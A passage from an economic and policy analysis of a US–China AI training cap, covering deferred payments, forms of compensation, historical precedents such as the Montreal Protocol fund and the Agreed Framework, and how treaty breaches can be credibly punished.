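
where 1.5 is what a cheat loses when its rival restarts.

Few recruits can afford such a bond. Edward Lazear showed in 1979 that a firm can get much the same effect by paying workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. The withheld fund follows this pattern and suits a state that can't or won't put up money in advance. But the fund holds almost nothing at the start. This does no harm in the running example, because the first day's inspections are good enough to deter cheating without a stake. If they had only a 20% chance of detecting it, the treaty would need a deposit of 1.3 on the first day.

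Delaying payment shifts the temptation to cheat from the recipient to the payer. A state that owes a rival 1.68 after two years has a reason not to pay, just as a firm that owes its older workers more than they produce has a reason to dismiss them. A firm that cheats its workers will find it harder to hire new ones, but a state that buys a single pause has less of this kind of reputation to protect. Default could also leave the recipient worse off than if it had never joined. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries that plan around promised benefits may become more dependent and more vulnerable when a leading state withdraws them.

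No court could make Washington or Beijing pay. In 2003, Jonathan Levin analyzed agreements that rest on promises of this kind and found that the parties can credibly promise no more than their future relationship is worth. To apply this to the cap, treat the payoffs as arriving every period. After inspections, the pause is worth 0.64 more per period than a race. A state that owes a bonus b each period can pay, and keep a gain of 0.64 − b in every later period, or refuse and start a race. It pays if

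b ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (0.64 − b), or b ≤ 0.64δ.

The largest credible bonus is 0.57 per period at a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.32 at a discount factor of 0.5. A payment due on the last day of the treaty is not credible at any size unless the two states expect to need each other afterwards, so someone other than the paying state must already hold any large sum due at the end.

Almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021). In a treaty, the holder of the deposits could enforce the part already deposited, but later contributions would have to rely on the states' interest in continuing the treaty.

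A payer may also hide how much it needs the treaty. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyzes a case where only the payer knows how well it would do without the relationship. If the payer sets the terms, it pretends to have poor alternatives to make its large promises believable, then breaks them. If the other side sets the terms, the payer exaggerates its alternatives to get a better deal. A government that privately did not fear a race could likewise offer generous deferred payments and then default. Its rival could protect itself by insisting on money in advance, which is expensive only for a payer that intends to default.

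A payer that doesn't want to default openly could falsely accuse the recipient of a breach just before a payment is due. This would save it the money and put the blame on the recipient. The treaty can reduce this temptation by sending forfeited money to a third party, such as a safety research fund that neither state controls. It also needs judges other than the payer, which could abuse the power to find a breach alone. If both states must agree on a finding, the guilty one will block it. A panel like the tribunal in The Hague, where neutral members hold the deciding votes, avoids both problems as long as the two states accept its rulings.

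Inspectors' honest mistakes also raise the amount needed. Suppose they wrongly accuse a compliant state 5% of the time, and the state loses only its stake each time. Complying then protects the stake less well, so the amount needed at month 24 rises from 1.98 to about 2.8. A state that expected such errors would also count the likely loss as a cost of joining.

### Forms of payment

A good payment for compliance is valuable to the recipient, easy to withhold and useless for cheating. None of the usual candidates is all three.

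| Form | Can the payer stop it after a breach? | Could it help a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Only what it has not yet paid | Indirectly, by paying for chips and researchers |
| Trade access | Yes, at some cost to its own firms | Little, unless it covers chips or the machines that make them |
| Use of models through the internet | Yes, immediately | Yes, if the models speed up AI research |
| Shares of AI revenue | Future income only | Indirectly, like cash |
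| Chips | Not after delivery, unless it can disable them | Directly |

Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more than goods of the same price because they can spend it on anything. But voters seldom like sending money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and a transfer to a strategic rival would be much harder to justify to voters.

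Trade access would not require such a transfer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews a proposal for certified states to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. It also cites a finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Trade can continue after a pause ends, so a state still has future benefits to lose as the last month approaches. However, no fund builds up, and a payer that closes its market also hurts its own companies.

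Sharing models gives a rival some of the benefits of the lead without the means to train its own models. Dennis and colleagues warn that some shared technologies could narrow the gap enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Aarne and Petrie suggest running the leader's model on the recipient's secured chips. The recipient could use the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. This would protect the recipient if the leader defaulted, but a recipient that cheated would also keep the model. Every direct payment between rivals involves this trade-off, which is the main reason to involve a neutral holder.

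Sharing revenue could reduce the temptation to cheat. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Suppose a similar arrangement between rivals gave the loser of a race a fraction s of what the winner gained. An unanswered breach would then be worth 3.2 − 3.2s. Once s passes 22%, this is less than the 2.5 from complying, and the treaty needs no inspections to deter cheating. But control in the running example includes military power, which produces no revenue to share. If only half the value of control is commercial, the loser would need 44% of that half. The arrangement also works only if a winner with overwhelming power keeps paying.

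China would probably most like to be paid in chips, but they are the worst form of payment for a training cap. Every chip that a follower adds to a secret program shortens the response window, so paying in chips increases the stake needed to deter such a program. Renting out computing power through the cloud is safer, because the provider can reduce or withdraw access. Another option is to deliver chips that need a digital license from abroad to keep running. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so that a payer could not shut down a recipient's chips with a false accusation. The recipient could not be one of the licensing states, because it could then approve its own breach, and a close ally in the group would cause the same problem.

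Chips might work better as a deposit. A country could keep some of its chips in a data center abroad, held by a party both sides accept, and still use them for permitted work. If it cheated, it would lose those chips and have less computing power in the race that followed.

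## Cases in which states were paid to hold back

No state has yet paid another to limit its AI training. But since 1990, governments have paid others to give up refrigerants, freeze nuclear reactors and dilute weapons uranium. Buyers of carbon credits have also paid factories to destroy a greenhouse gas. The payments for refrigerants and uranium largely achieved their aims. The carbon credits encouraged factories to make more of the gas so they could be paid to destroy it, and the reactor freeze ended and the recipient built nuclear weapons.

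### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the richer members agreed to cover the cost through a Multilateral Fund, which opened in 1991. The Protocol's limits on trade with non-members gave developing countries another reason to join.

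The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to a substitute. For a refrigerator factory, these can include new equipment, retraining and, for a limited time, the higher price of the substitute, minus anything the factory saves. An executive committee, in which developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats, limits how much the Fund will pay per kilogram of chemical phased out. A country can therefore recover most of its costs but makes no profit from having more to phase out. The Fund also refused to pay for converting CFC factories built after July 1995, so nobody could build one to collect the money. Companies that switched early from CFCs to HFCs, a newer group of refrigerants that members are now phasing down, can claim the cost of converting again on the same terms as first-time applicants, according to the United Nations Environment Programme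 (UNEP).

The early grants went to individual factories, so other factories in the same country could still expand. From the late 1990s, the Fund signed agreements with whole countries instead. Each agreement divided the money into instalments and set a national limit that fell over several years. To collect the next instalment, a country generally needed independent verification that it had met its latest targets. If it missed one, the committee could deduct a fixed sum for every tonne above the limit. China's 1999 agreement to close its CFC factories was worth $150 million over about ten years, and India's was worth $82 million.

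By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries had phased out about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, so approved spending came to about $9 per weighted kilogram. These countries no longer use CFCs or several other groups of chemicals, and should finish phasing out HCFCs, the main remaining group, by 2030.

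Donors have reliably replenished the Fund every three years, with an average of about $500 million each time, according to IGSD (2023), an environmental policy institute. New contributions were $474 million for 2003–2005, as CSRwire reported, and $475 million for 2021–2023. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) notes that the pandemic delayed agreement on the later sum until July 2022, halfway through the period it covered.

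The most serious known breach came after developing countries had officially stopped making CFCs. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A second team traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for pilot projects in regional air monitoring. Detecting the breach took about six years, which was soon enough to protect an ozone layer that recovers over decades. In the running example, the response window for a secret training program is at most 12 months, and a training run leaves no chemical trace in the air.

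### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Carbon markets paid factories to destroy a related chemical, HFC-23, which is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. One tonne of it warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let factories in developing countries earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent, that they kept out of the air. A factory that burned a tonne of HFC-23 could therefore sell 11,700 credits to governments and companies in richer countries.

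Destroying the waste gas HFC-23 cost about 22 cents per credit, and a credit could sell for as much as $16, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* At those prices, a factory would spend about $2,600 to destroy a tonne and receive $187,000. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, put the profits from credits at up to five times those from selling the refrigerant in *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010).

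Negotiators had seen the danger. At their first meeting, the Kyoto parties recognized that credits for new factories could raise production of both gases, as a paper from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, records. For existing factories, the rules used past production to limit how many credits each could earn. Studies of the factories' own data suggest that some then produced up to those limits:

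- Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it.
- A submission published by Carbon Market Watch (2010) found that a factory's yearly output of HCFC-22 very often just matched or exceeded the amount eligible for credits. For several years, two factories had produced less than that amount, so they had room to expand just to earn credits.
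- In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined Russian factories in a sister scheme. Their output of waste gases rose to record levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas.

Comparing the same factory with and without credits gives fairly strong evidence that the credits changed its behavior, since its owner and equipment usually stay the same. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) recounts that the World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method. The effect on the climate is less certain, because the limits also led factories to destroy some gas without earning credits. Economists later estimated that this nearly offset the excess credits.

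Buyers more clearly overpaid, spending several billion dollars on about 260 million credits, according to the PR Newswire press release *CDM Methodology for HFC-23 Credits Should be Retired*. Destroying the gas would have cost about $57 million, or 22 cents per credit. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, explains that the credits also subsidized extra production of HCFC-22, which lowered its price and discouraged users from switching to substitutes. NRDC proposed paying what the destruction cost, much as the Multilateral Fund does. The scheme's board tightened its rules in 2011, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

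This scheme failed because buyers paid for gas destroyed when they wanted less gas made, and they paid far more than destroying it cost. Poor measurement was not the cause, since a factory can meter the gas it burns. A training treaty would repeat the mistake if it paid states more for each chip they scrapped than a new chip cost.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the early 1990s, North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for bombs, a plant to extract the plutonium, and two larger reactors under construction. The larger ones would have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. That would be enough for more than 40 weapons, according to Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*. After a crisis in which the Clinton administration planned for an attack on the site, the two governments signed the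 *Agreed Framework* (1994), which set out a sequence of exchanges:

- North Korea would freeze all these facilities within a month and let international inspectors monitor the freeze.
- An American-led group of countries would supply heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy, rising to 500,000 tons a year.
- The group would also supply two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003.
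- Once a significant part of that project was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made in the past.
- It would finish dismantling the old facilities when the new reactors were complete.

Each side could therefore withhold its later steps if the other fell behind. But the reactors, the most valuable payment, were due years after the freeze, so the payer had the usual temptation to default on a deferred payment. North Korea also kept the frozen facilities and could restart the small reactor quickly.

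The oil often arrived late. North Korea had received 1.9 million tons by July 1999, at a cost of $222 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999). KEDO, the organization that supplied the oil, relied on yearly contributions from governments and owed about $46 million by May 1997. It delivered nothing in some months and more than a fifth of a year's supply in October 1996. KEDO had also promised a fixed quantity, which exposed it to increases in the price of oil. The yearly cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

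President Clinton had promised in a letter to use the full powers of his office to provide the oil and the reactors, subject to congressional approval. The Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress the next month. The reactors fell far behind schedule. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, KEDO poured the first concrete only in August 2002, and the first reactor could not have started before 2008.

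North Korea first responded in ways it could easily reverse. It threatened in 1997 to abandon the agreement, and it began maintenance work at the frozen plutonium plant after KEDO fell behind with the oil, according to testimony to the U.S. Senate. It also bought equipment from Pakistan for enriching uranium with centrifuges, a second route to the bomb. In October 2002, an American envoy told North Korean officials that the United States knew about this program. KEDO stopped the oil deliveries the next month. In December, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor, and it then expelled the inspectors. It withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

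### Who failed first

The United States said that North Korea took oil under the Agreed Framework while secretly preparing to enrich uranium for bombs. *North Korean Nuclear Program* (Boucher, 2002), a State Department statement, called the enrichment a violation of the agreement and said that North Korean officials had admitted to it. The agreement did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants.

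In its reply of October 25, 2002, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, North Korea accused the United States of breaking all four articles of the agreement. It said that after eight years the reactor project had got no further than preparing the site. It also said that the United States had kept its sanctions, named North Korea part of an "axis of evil" and listed it as a possible nuclear target, despite promising assurances against nuclear attack. It complained that the United States was demanding inspections before they were due. North Korea said the envoy had produced no evidence of enrichment, but it claimed a right to nuclear weapons.

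The order of events partly supports North Korea's case. The oil was late from the first years, and Sigal, an American specialist on Korea, dates the centrifuge purchases to 1998, after the threat to quit. But that doesn't prove late payments caused the purchases, because North Korea may have wanted a second route to the bomb anyway. Late oil deliveries are also a much smaller breach than a secret weapons program. But the scale of that program in 2002 is uncertain. The CIA wrote that year that North Korea was building a plant able to supply two or more weapons a year, but Arms Control Wonk (2007) noted that the agency's later reports on the same period were vaguer. North Korea did show visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010.

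Pollack concludes that neither government still saw much reason to keep the agreement, and that the intelligence gave both grounds for abandoning it. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the deal. George W. Bush had inherited the agreement from a predecessor he considered too generous, much as Donald Trump later inherited the Iran nuclear deal.

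The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis argues in 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015) that North Korea had largely kept its promises on plutonium. The United States could have kept the freeze and negotiated separately about enrichment. It gave up the freeze when it stopped the oil, even though the fuel stored at Yongbyon contained an estimated 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium. North Korea extracted the plutonium and tested a bomb in 2006. Hecker and Serbin (2021) estimate in *North Korea Hinge Points* that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008 and enough for about 45 in 2020. Nobody can know how long the freeze would otherwise have lasted, but the penalty set back American aims more than the breach had by then.

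### The purchase of Russian weapons uranium

The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with far more weapons uranium than it needed and little money to guard it. In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years. Russia would first dilute the uranium from about 90% fissile isotope to the 4 or 5% that power stations use. The expected price was $12 billion.

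USEC, the American buyer, paid for the enrichment work in each shipment within 60 days of receiving it, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). Neither side therefore had much to lose at any one time. If USEC had stopped paying, Russia would have lost payment for a few shipments and could have kept the rest of its uranium.

This protection soon proved useful, because the enrichment work made up only two-thirds of the value. The other third was the natural uranium that a buyer would normally supply for enrichment. USEC did not have to pay for this uranium until it used or sold it, and an earlier settlement over cheap Russian exports kept the uranium off the American market. The uranium piled up at USEC's plants, and Russia received nothing for it. Russia halted deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into 1999. By the end of 1999, it had diluted 75 tonnes instead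 of the planned 94. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004) gives a State Department official's account of the dispute.

The governments settled the matter in March 1999. Congress paid $325 million for the natural uranium from the previous two years, three Western companies received an option to buy most of the later supply, and Russia could take back whatever they did not want. Deliveries then resumed. The interruption did little lasting harm because the undelivered uranium stayed in Russia, whereas North Korea began producing bomb material when it suspended its side of a bargain.

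Monitoring was good but incomplete. American inspectors visited the Russian plants, and instruments on the pipes measured the uranium before and after dilution. GAO pointed out in 2000 that Americans still could not watch Russia dismantle the warheads, so they could not confirm where the uranium had come from. Dilution limited the harm from this gap, because it makes weapons uranium useless for bombs whatever its source.

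Russia also had little reason to enrich new uranium to weapons grade for sale, unlike the factories that had made extra HFC-23 to be paid for destroying it. By Timbie's figures, a year's deliveries contained 5.5 million units of enrichment work. The material used for dilution had already taken about 4 million units, and enriching another 30 tonnes to weapons grade would have taken nearly 6 million more, for a total of about 10 million. Selling ordinary new reactor fuel as diluted weapons uranium would have been an easier fraud, and the instruments were installed to prevent it.

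The last shipment reached Baltimore on December 10, 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). Pavlov and Rybachenkov report in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* that Russia may have earned as much as $17 billion. In 1999 the deal supplied almost 3% of the Russian federal government's revenue. That year nationalists in the Russian parliament tried to end the agreement, arguing that it sold a strategic reserve too cheaply. Rybachenkov, then a diplomat, told them that by Western estimates Russia would still have about 700 tonnes. Parliament rejected the proposal.

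The same deal helped remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send reactor fuel to Ukraine, which in return gave up the 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory. Ukraine also received security assurances, but Russia broke them when it seized Crimea in 2014, after Ukraine had given up all the warheads it could have withheld.

### How close the cases come to a training cap

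| Arrangement | Could the payer measure what it paid for? | Did payment follow performance? | Did the payer keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Mostly, though illegal CFC-11 went unnoticed for years | Yes, in instalments | Yes |
| HFC-23 credits | Yes, but this was the wrong quantity | Yes | Yes, until it tightened the rules |
| Agreed Framework | The reactor freeze, but not secret enrichment | Oil came during the freeze, and the reactors were due later | Oil was often late, and the reactors never came |
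| Uranium purchase | Yes, except for the origin in warheads | Yes, within 60 days for two-thirds of the value | For two-thirds from the start, and for the rest from 1999 |

The two successes involved little strategic danger. A country that secretly makes CFCs earns some money but gains no power over its neighbors, so the Fund only had to cover the cost of alternatives. Russia sold surplus military uranium but kept a large nuclear arsenal. Neither case shows that money can persuade a state to give up something it thinks it needs for its security.

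North Korea's case is the closest to a training cap. The payments had to be worth more to its government than a weapon it believed could prevent an invasion, and a secret second route to a bomb could defeat the inspections at Yongbyon. But the United States, which was paying, had less at stake than it would under a cap, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons and could still deter North Korea if the North cheated successfully. It also accepted no limit on its own arsenal as part of the deal, whereas Washington and Beijing would both have to stop training above the cap, and each would have reason to fear the other's secret program.

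Compliance with a cap would also be harder to measure than compliance with the uranium purchase. Russia delivered material that the buyer could weigh, while a cap mainly requires states to refrain from training runs. A treaty could turn part of this obligation into deliveries by paying states for each chip they moved into a jointly supervised data center, provided they had bought the chip before a set date. Prompt payment would limit what either side could lose. But states would choose which chips to move, and a state that planned to cheat would keep the ones it needed.

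## Punishing a breach together

When the United States stopped sending oil to North Korea in 2002, it punished a breach but also ended a reactor freeze it wanted to keep. The main penalty for breaching a training cap, a return to racing, would also hurt the state imposing it. In the running example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 per period under the cap and 1.0 in a race, so both would rather forgive a past breach than race. A state that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

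### The temptation to forgive

Grim trigger, the threat to race forever after any breach, is credible in the sense that neither state would gain by pausing alone once the race had begun. But the violator can propose that both states forget the breach and return to the cap, and its rival gains 1.5 per period by agreeing.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that players who can negotiate an agreement can also renegotiate it after someone cheats. It calls a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if the plan never leads to a situation that all the players like less than another situation the same plan could produce. Grim trigger fails this test because both states prefer the pause before a breach to the race after it.

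A punishment passes the test if at least one player would refuse to cancel it. In the simplest version for a training cap, the violator pauses for one period while the other state advances, and then both return to the cap. The violator gets T in the period of the breach and S in the next, so complying is at least as good when

C + δC ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S) = 0.7/1.9 = 0.37.

The punisher gets 3.2 during the punishment instead of 2.5, so it has no reason to forgive the violator. The violator does better by submitting if its discount factor is at least 0.4/1.9, or about 0.21. It could race during the punishment and get 1.0 instead of 0.6, but it would then have to serve the punishment in the next period and wait longer for the cap to resume.

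The economist Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s how such punishments work in general. A harsh phase comes first, then cooperation resumes, and anyone who refuses to take part starts the harsh phase again. A longer harsh phase doesn't always help. The threat of a two-period pause would be enough to deter a violation at a discount factor of 0.29, but the violator would submit to the pause only at 0.46 or more. In some of Abreu's examples, all the members of a cartel flood the market temporarily, so the innocent firms suffer too and would rather skip the punishment. Farrell and Maskin's test rules out punishments that the innocent parties would rather skip.

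Farrell and Maskin prove that, under this test, patient players in a two-player prisoner's dilemma can still sustain any outcome that gives both more than they would get if both always cheated. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in the proof of the general theorem behind this result but showed that the theorem's conditions for sustaining an outcome are still correct. The test is more restrictive in other games. Two firms that compete on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least close to a third of it. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, the players cannot sustain any cooperation, because they cannot hurt a cheat without hurting themselves.

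### When the punishment is itself an advance

Letting the wronged state break the same rule for one period is an acceptable punishment in a trade dispute, but a poor one when breaking the rule endangers everyone. In Gan's numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 10% when both states pause and 20% when one advances. If those risks applied in each period, a breach followed by this punishment would carry a 36% chance of catastrophe over two periods, compared with 19% if both states had complied. Countries that had neither broken nor enforced the treaty would share that risk.

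The advance is also hard to undo. A cartel can cut its output again after a price war, but states that have both advanced still know how to build more capable systems, even if they delete the models. When they return to the cap, they are closer to a decisive level of AI, so a secret program would need less time to reach it.

The violator may also race rather than submit to the punishment. Suppose the punisher's advance is decisive with probability q, in which case the punisher gets 3.2 and the violator 0.6 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the violator prefers racing to submitting when q is above about 77%.

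If both governments see the same risks, the punisher's gain from advancing, T − C, equals the gain that tempted the violator to cheat. But they may see different risks. A government that puts the risk of a lone advance at 36% values it at 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 it gets under the cap, so it would rather forgive a violation than punish it this way. A rival that puts the risk at only 20% is still tempted to cheat. The threat therefore fails when the more worried government has to deter the less worried one, which is when it is most needed.

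If the punisher gains from punishing, it has a motive to accuse an innocent rival. If others believed the accusation, the punisher would gain 0.7, on top of any lead it kept.

Reparations avoid the extra risk because both states keep their programs paused. If a state would have to pay an amount p in the period after a breach, it complies when δp ≥ 0.7. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a payment of 0.78 is enough. The victim would want to collect the payment, so neither state has to restart its program to make the threat believable.

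| Punishment | Discount factor needed | Punisher's payoff per period of punishment | Chance of catastrophe per period of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 0.32 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Both race for one period | 0.47 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Violator pauses for one period while the other advances | 0.37 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Violator pays 1.9 while both pause | 0.37 | 4.4 | 10% |

The difficulty is making the violator pay. If the only consequence of missing a payment is that it falls due again next period, a state can postpone it forever. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) make a similar objection to the Kyoto Protocol in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*. The protocol required a country that missed its target to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, so a country that never met its obligations would never face a penalty.

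A deposit with a neutral holder solves this. If independent judges decide whether a breach took place, paying the forfeited money to the victim is better than sending it to a research fund, because a victim that received the money would insist on the penalty. Sending it to a research fund removes the motive for false accusations, but it also leaves the victim with nothing to gain from pressing a true one, and the violator could offer the victim something to drop the case.

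### Who bears the cost of punishing

A treaty with more than two members can provide for a joint penalty, such as an embargo on the violator by all the other members, but each member would prefer the others to impose it. Suppose that ten states consider an embargo. Each state that joins loses 1 in trade and makes all ten safer by an amount worth 0.3 to each. If all ten join, each has a net gain of 2, but a state that stays out while the other nine join gains 2.7. Whatever the others do, joining leaves a state 0.7 worse off than staying out, so no state has a reason to join.

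One solution is to treat a refusal to punish as a breach. Farrell and Maskin use this rule in their general construction, where a player who fails to carry out a punishment becomes the next to suffer one. The rule works only if the other states can see who is really enforcing the embargo and want to punish a friendly state for trading with the violator.

Another solution is for the embargo to start only when enough states have committed to it. A rule requiring all ten would deter refusal if states believed that a single refusal would stop the embargo. But the other nine would still gain 1.7 each by going ahead, so they would probably drop the rule, and the refusing state knows this. A minimum of four is more credible. Four states gain 0.2 each, but if one left, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they would give up. The likely result is an embargo by four states, with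 the other six benefiting without taking part.

This example follows a model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998). A country that cooperates bears a cost c and receives d for each country that cooperates, itself included. A country that doesn't cooperate receives b for each country that does. After a breach, the violator has to cooperate for one period while the other countries don't. Barrett also works out how many countries can sustain full cooperation when they interact repeatedly and can renegotiate.

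Each punisher then gets b. If all N countries forgive the breach and go on cooperating, each gets dN − c. The punishers will carry out the threat only if b ≥ dN − c, which means

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The larger the gains from cooperation, the more the punishers lose by suspending it, and the fewer countries can make the threat believable. If b and d are both 3 and c is 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation, although five countries would gain 11 each from it. If b and d are both 1 and c is 149, the limit is 150 countries, but each gains only 1. Barrett uses this relationship to explain why nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries wanted to ban the chemicals whatever others did, so the treaty added less to what they gained.

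Two countries always pass Barrett's test, which is encouraging for a cap between the United States and China. A treaty among many equal AI powers would be harder to enforce by suspending the cap. But the model assumes that countries are identical and that they all share the benefit, as they would a stable climate. A lower risk of catastrophe is shared in this way, but one state gains control over AI at another's expense. A state tempted by control may therefore be more willing to punish than Barrett's formula implies.

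Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested Barrett's theory on 40 students in Oslo, who played for money in groups of five or ten. In each round, each student either kept a sum or gave all of it to the group, and each gift paid every member 3 units. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The theory predicts three contributors when a gift costs 6 units and five when it costs 12, regardless of group size.

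| Cost of a gift | Groups of five: predicted share giving | Groups of five: actual share | Groups of ten: predicted share giving | Groups of ten: actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 60% | 43% | 30% | 50% |
| 12 units | 100% | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Higher costs reduced giving instead of increasing it, even after the researchers explained the strategy and named the students who were supposed to give. But the students could not talk to each other, and Barrett's argument depends on negotiators who can. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't find this equilibrium by themselves than that governments couldn't write it into a treaty.

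### Penalties that keep the total constant

Barrett's limit assumes that all the other members punish. Heitzig and colleagues mention later work in which fewer do, and Barrett's own numbers show why this helps. With five countries, b = d = 3 and c = 4, a violator gains 1 by cheating for a period. If only one of the others then stops cooperating for a period while the violator resumes, the violator gets 8 instead of 11, which is enough to deter a patient country. The punisher gets 12 instead of 11, so it prefers punishing to forgiving. But the other three also fall to 8, and they could afford to pay the punisher not to punish.

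Heitzig and colleagues avoid even this loss by shifting the burden from the innocent members to the violator. Their rule sets each member's obligation for the next period:

new obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

A treaty on training would oblige each state to stay within an allowance. Suppose three states may each use 100 units of computing power for training in a year, and one uses 130. Its overrun is 30, and the average overrun is 10. Each state's next allowance is adjusted by 1.5 times the difference between its overrun and the average. The state that overran therefore drops by 30 to 70, and the other two get 115 each. If all three keep to these allowances, they return to 100 the year after.

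Total training stays at 300 throughout and the punishers gain, which removes the worst feature of punishment by advancing. If the negotiators chose the best total, no other arrangement can make every member better off, so the members have no common reason to cancel the penalty. Heitzig and colleagues prove that neither a single member nor a group can gain by deviating if the factor is large enough. When all members benefit equally, any factor above 1/δ is enough, or about 1.11 when the discount factor δ is 0.9. Small mistakes lead to small corrections and don't build up over time.

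The proof assumes that everyone's contribution becomes public after each period and that obligations can grow without limit. Neither assumption fits a secret training program. A state's allowance can't fall below zero, and a large forbidden run might be worth more to the state than all the allowances it would lose. Under a complete pause, there are no allowances to redistribute. The scheme therefore suits modest overruns under a ceiling, such as a developer exceeding its budget by a few percent, while deliberate breakouts need stronger penalties.

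Milder penalties have drawbacks in other schemes too. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) examines games with a known end date, where cooperation would normally unravel from the last round backwards. Players build up stakes that they get back at the end only if they have cooperated. In an example with eight players and ten rounds, everyone stops cooperating after a breach, which harms the players who complied and, in a climate treaty, the climate. If some players keep cooperating instead, the violator still benefits from their efforts, so the final refund has to be larger to deter a breach. Plan A could use such refunds because it has a planned end date, but states would have to put up more money if the punishment were milder.

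### Why most treaties manage without punishment

Governments keep most of their treaties, and few treaties provide for serious penalties. A group of scholars led by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded in the 1990s that punishment is mostly unnecessary. They argued that states usually break agreements because the terms are unclear, because they lack the means to comply or because circumstances have changed. They therefore considered negotiation, technical help and openness more useful than sanctions, which are expensive and easiest for strong countries to use against weak ones.

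Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments mostly choose to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A good record of compliance with those treaties is therefore weak evidence that governments would comply with more demanding ones. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it requires governments to change their behavior, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

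In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. As the agreed tariff falls, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a two-period punishment to hold. Even an endless punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

A cap set above anything developers planned to train would be shallow, and the states might keep it without penalties. A pause would be very deep, because both countries are spending heavily to do what it forbids. Barrett distinguishes the problem of keeping a treaty from that of joining one. The Chayeses consider only the first, and Downs and colleagues do not separate the two. In Barrett's model, a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving a treaty is also strong enough to stop it from cheating, because cheating can harm the other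 members no more than leaving would. This assumes that the other members can see the cheating. Leaving a training cap openly gives a rival time to react, so a state may prefer to stay in and cheat.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Inspectors will sometimes report a breach that never happened. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel with a similar problem. Its firms can see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a member has cheated or just that demand is weak. The firms agree to flood the market for a fixed time whenever the price drops below a trigger level, and then to return to the agreed output.

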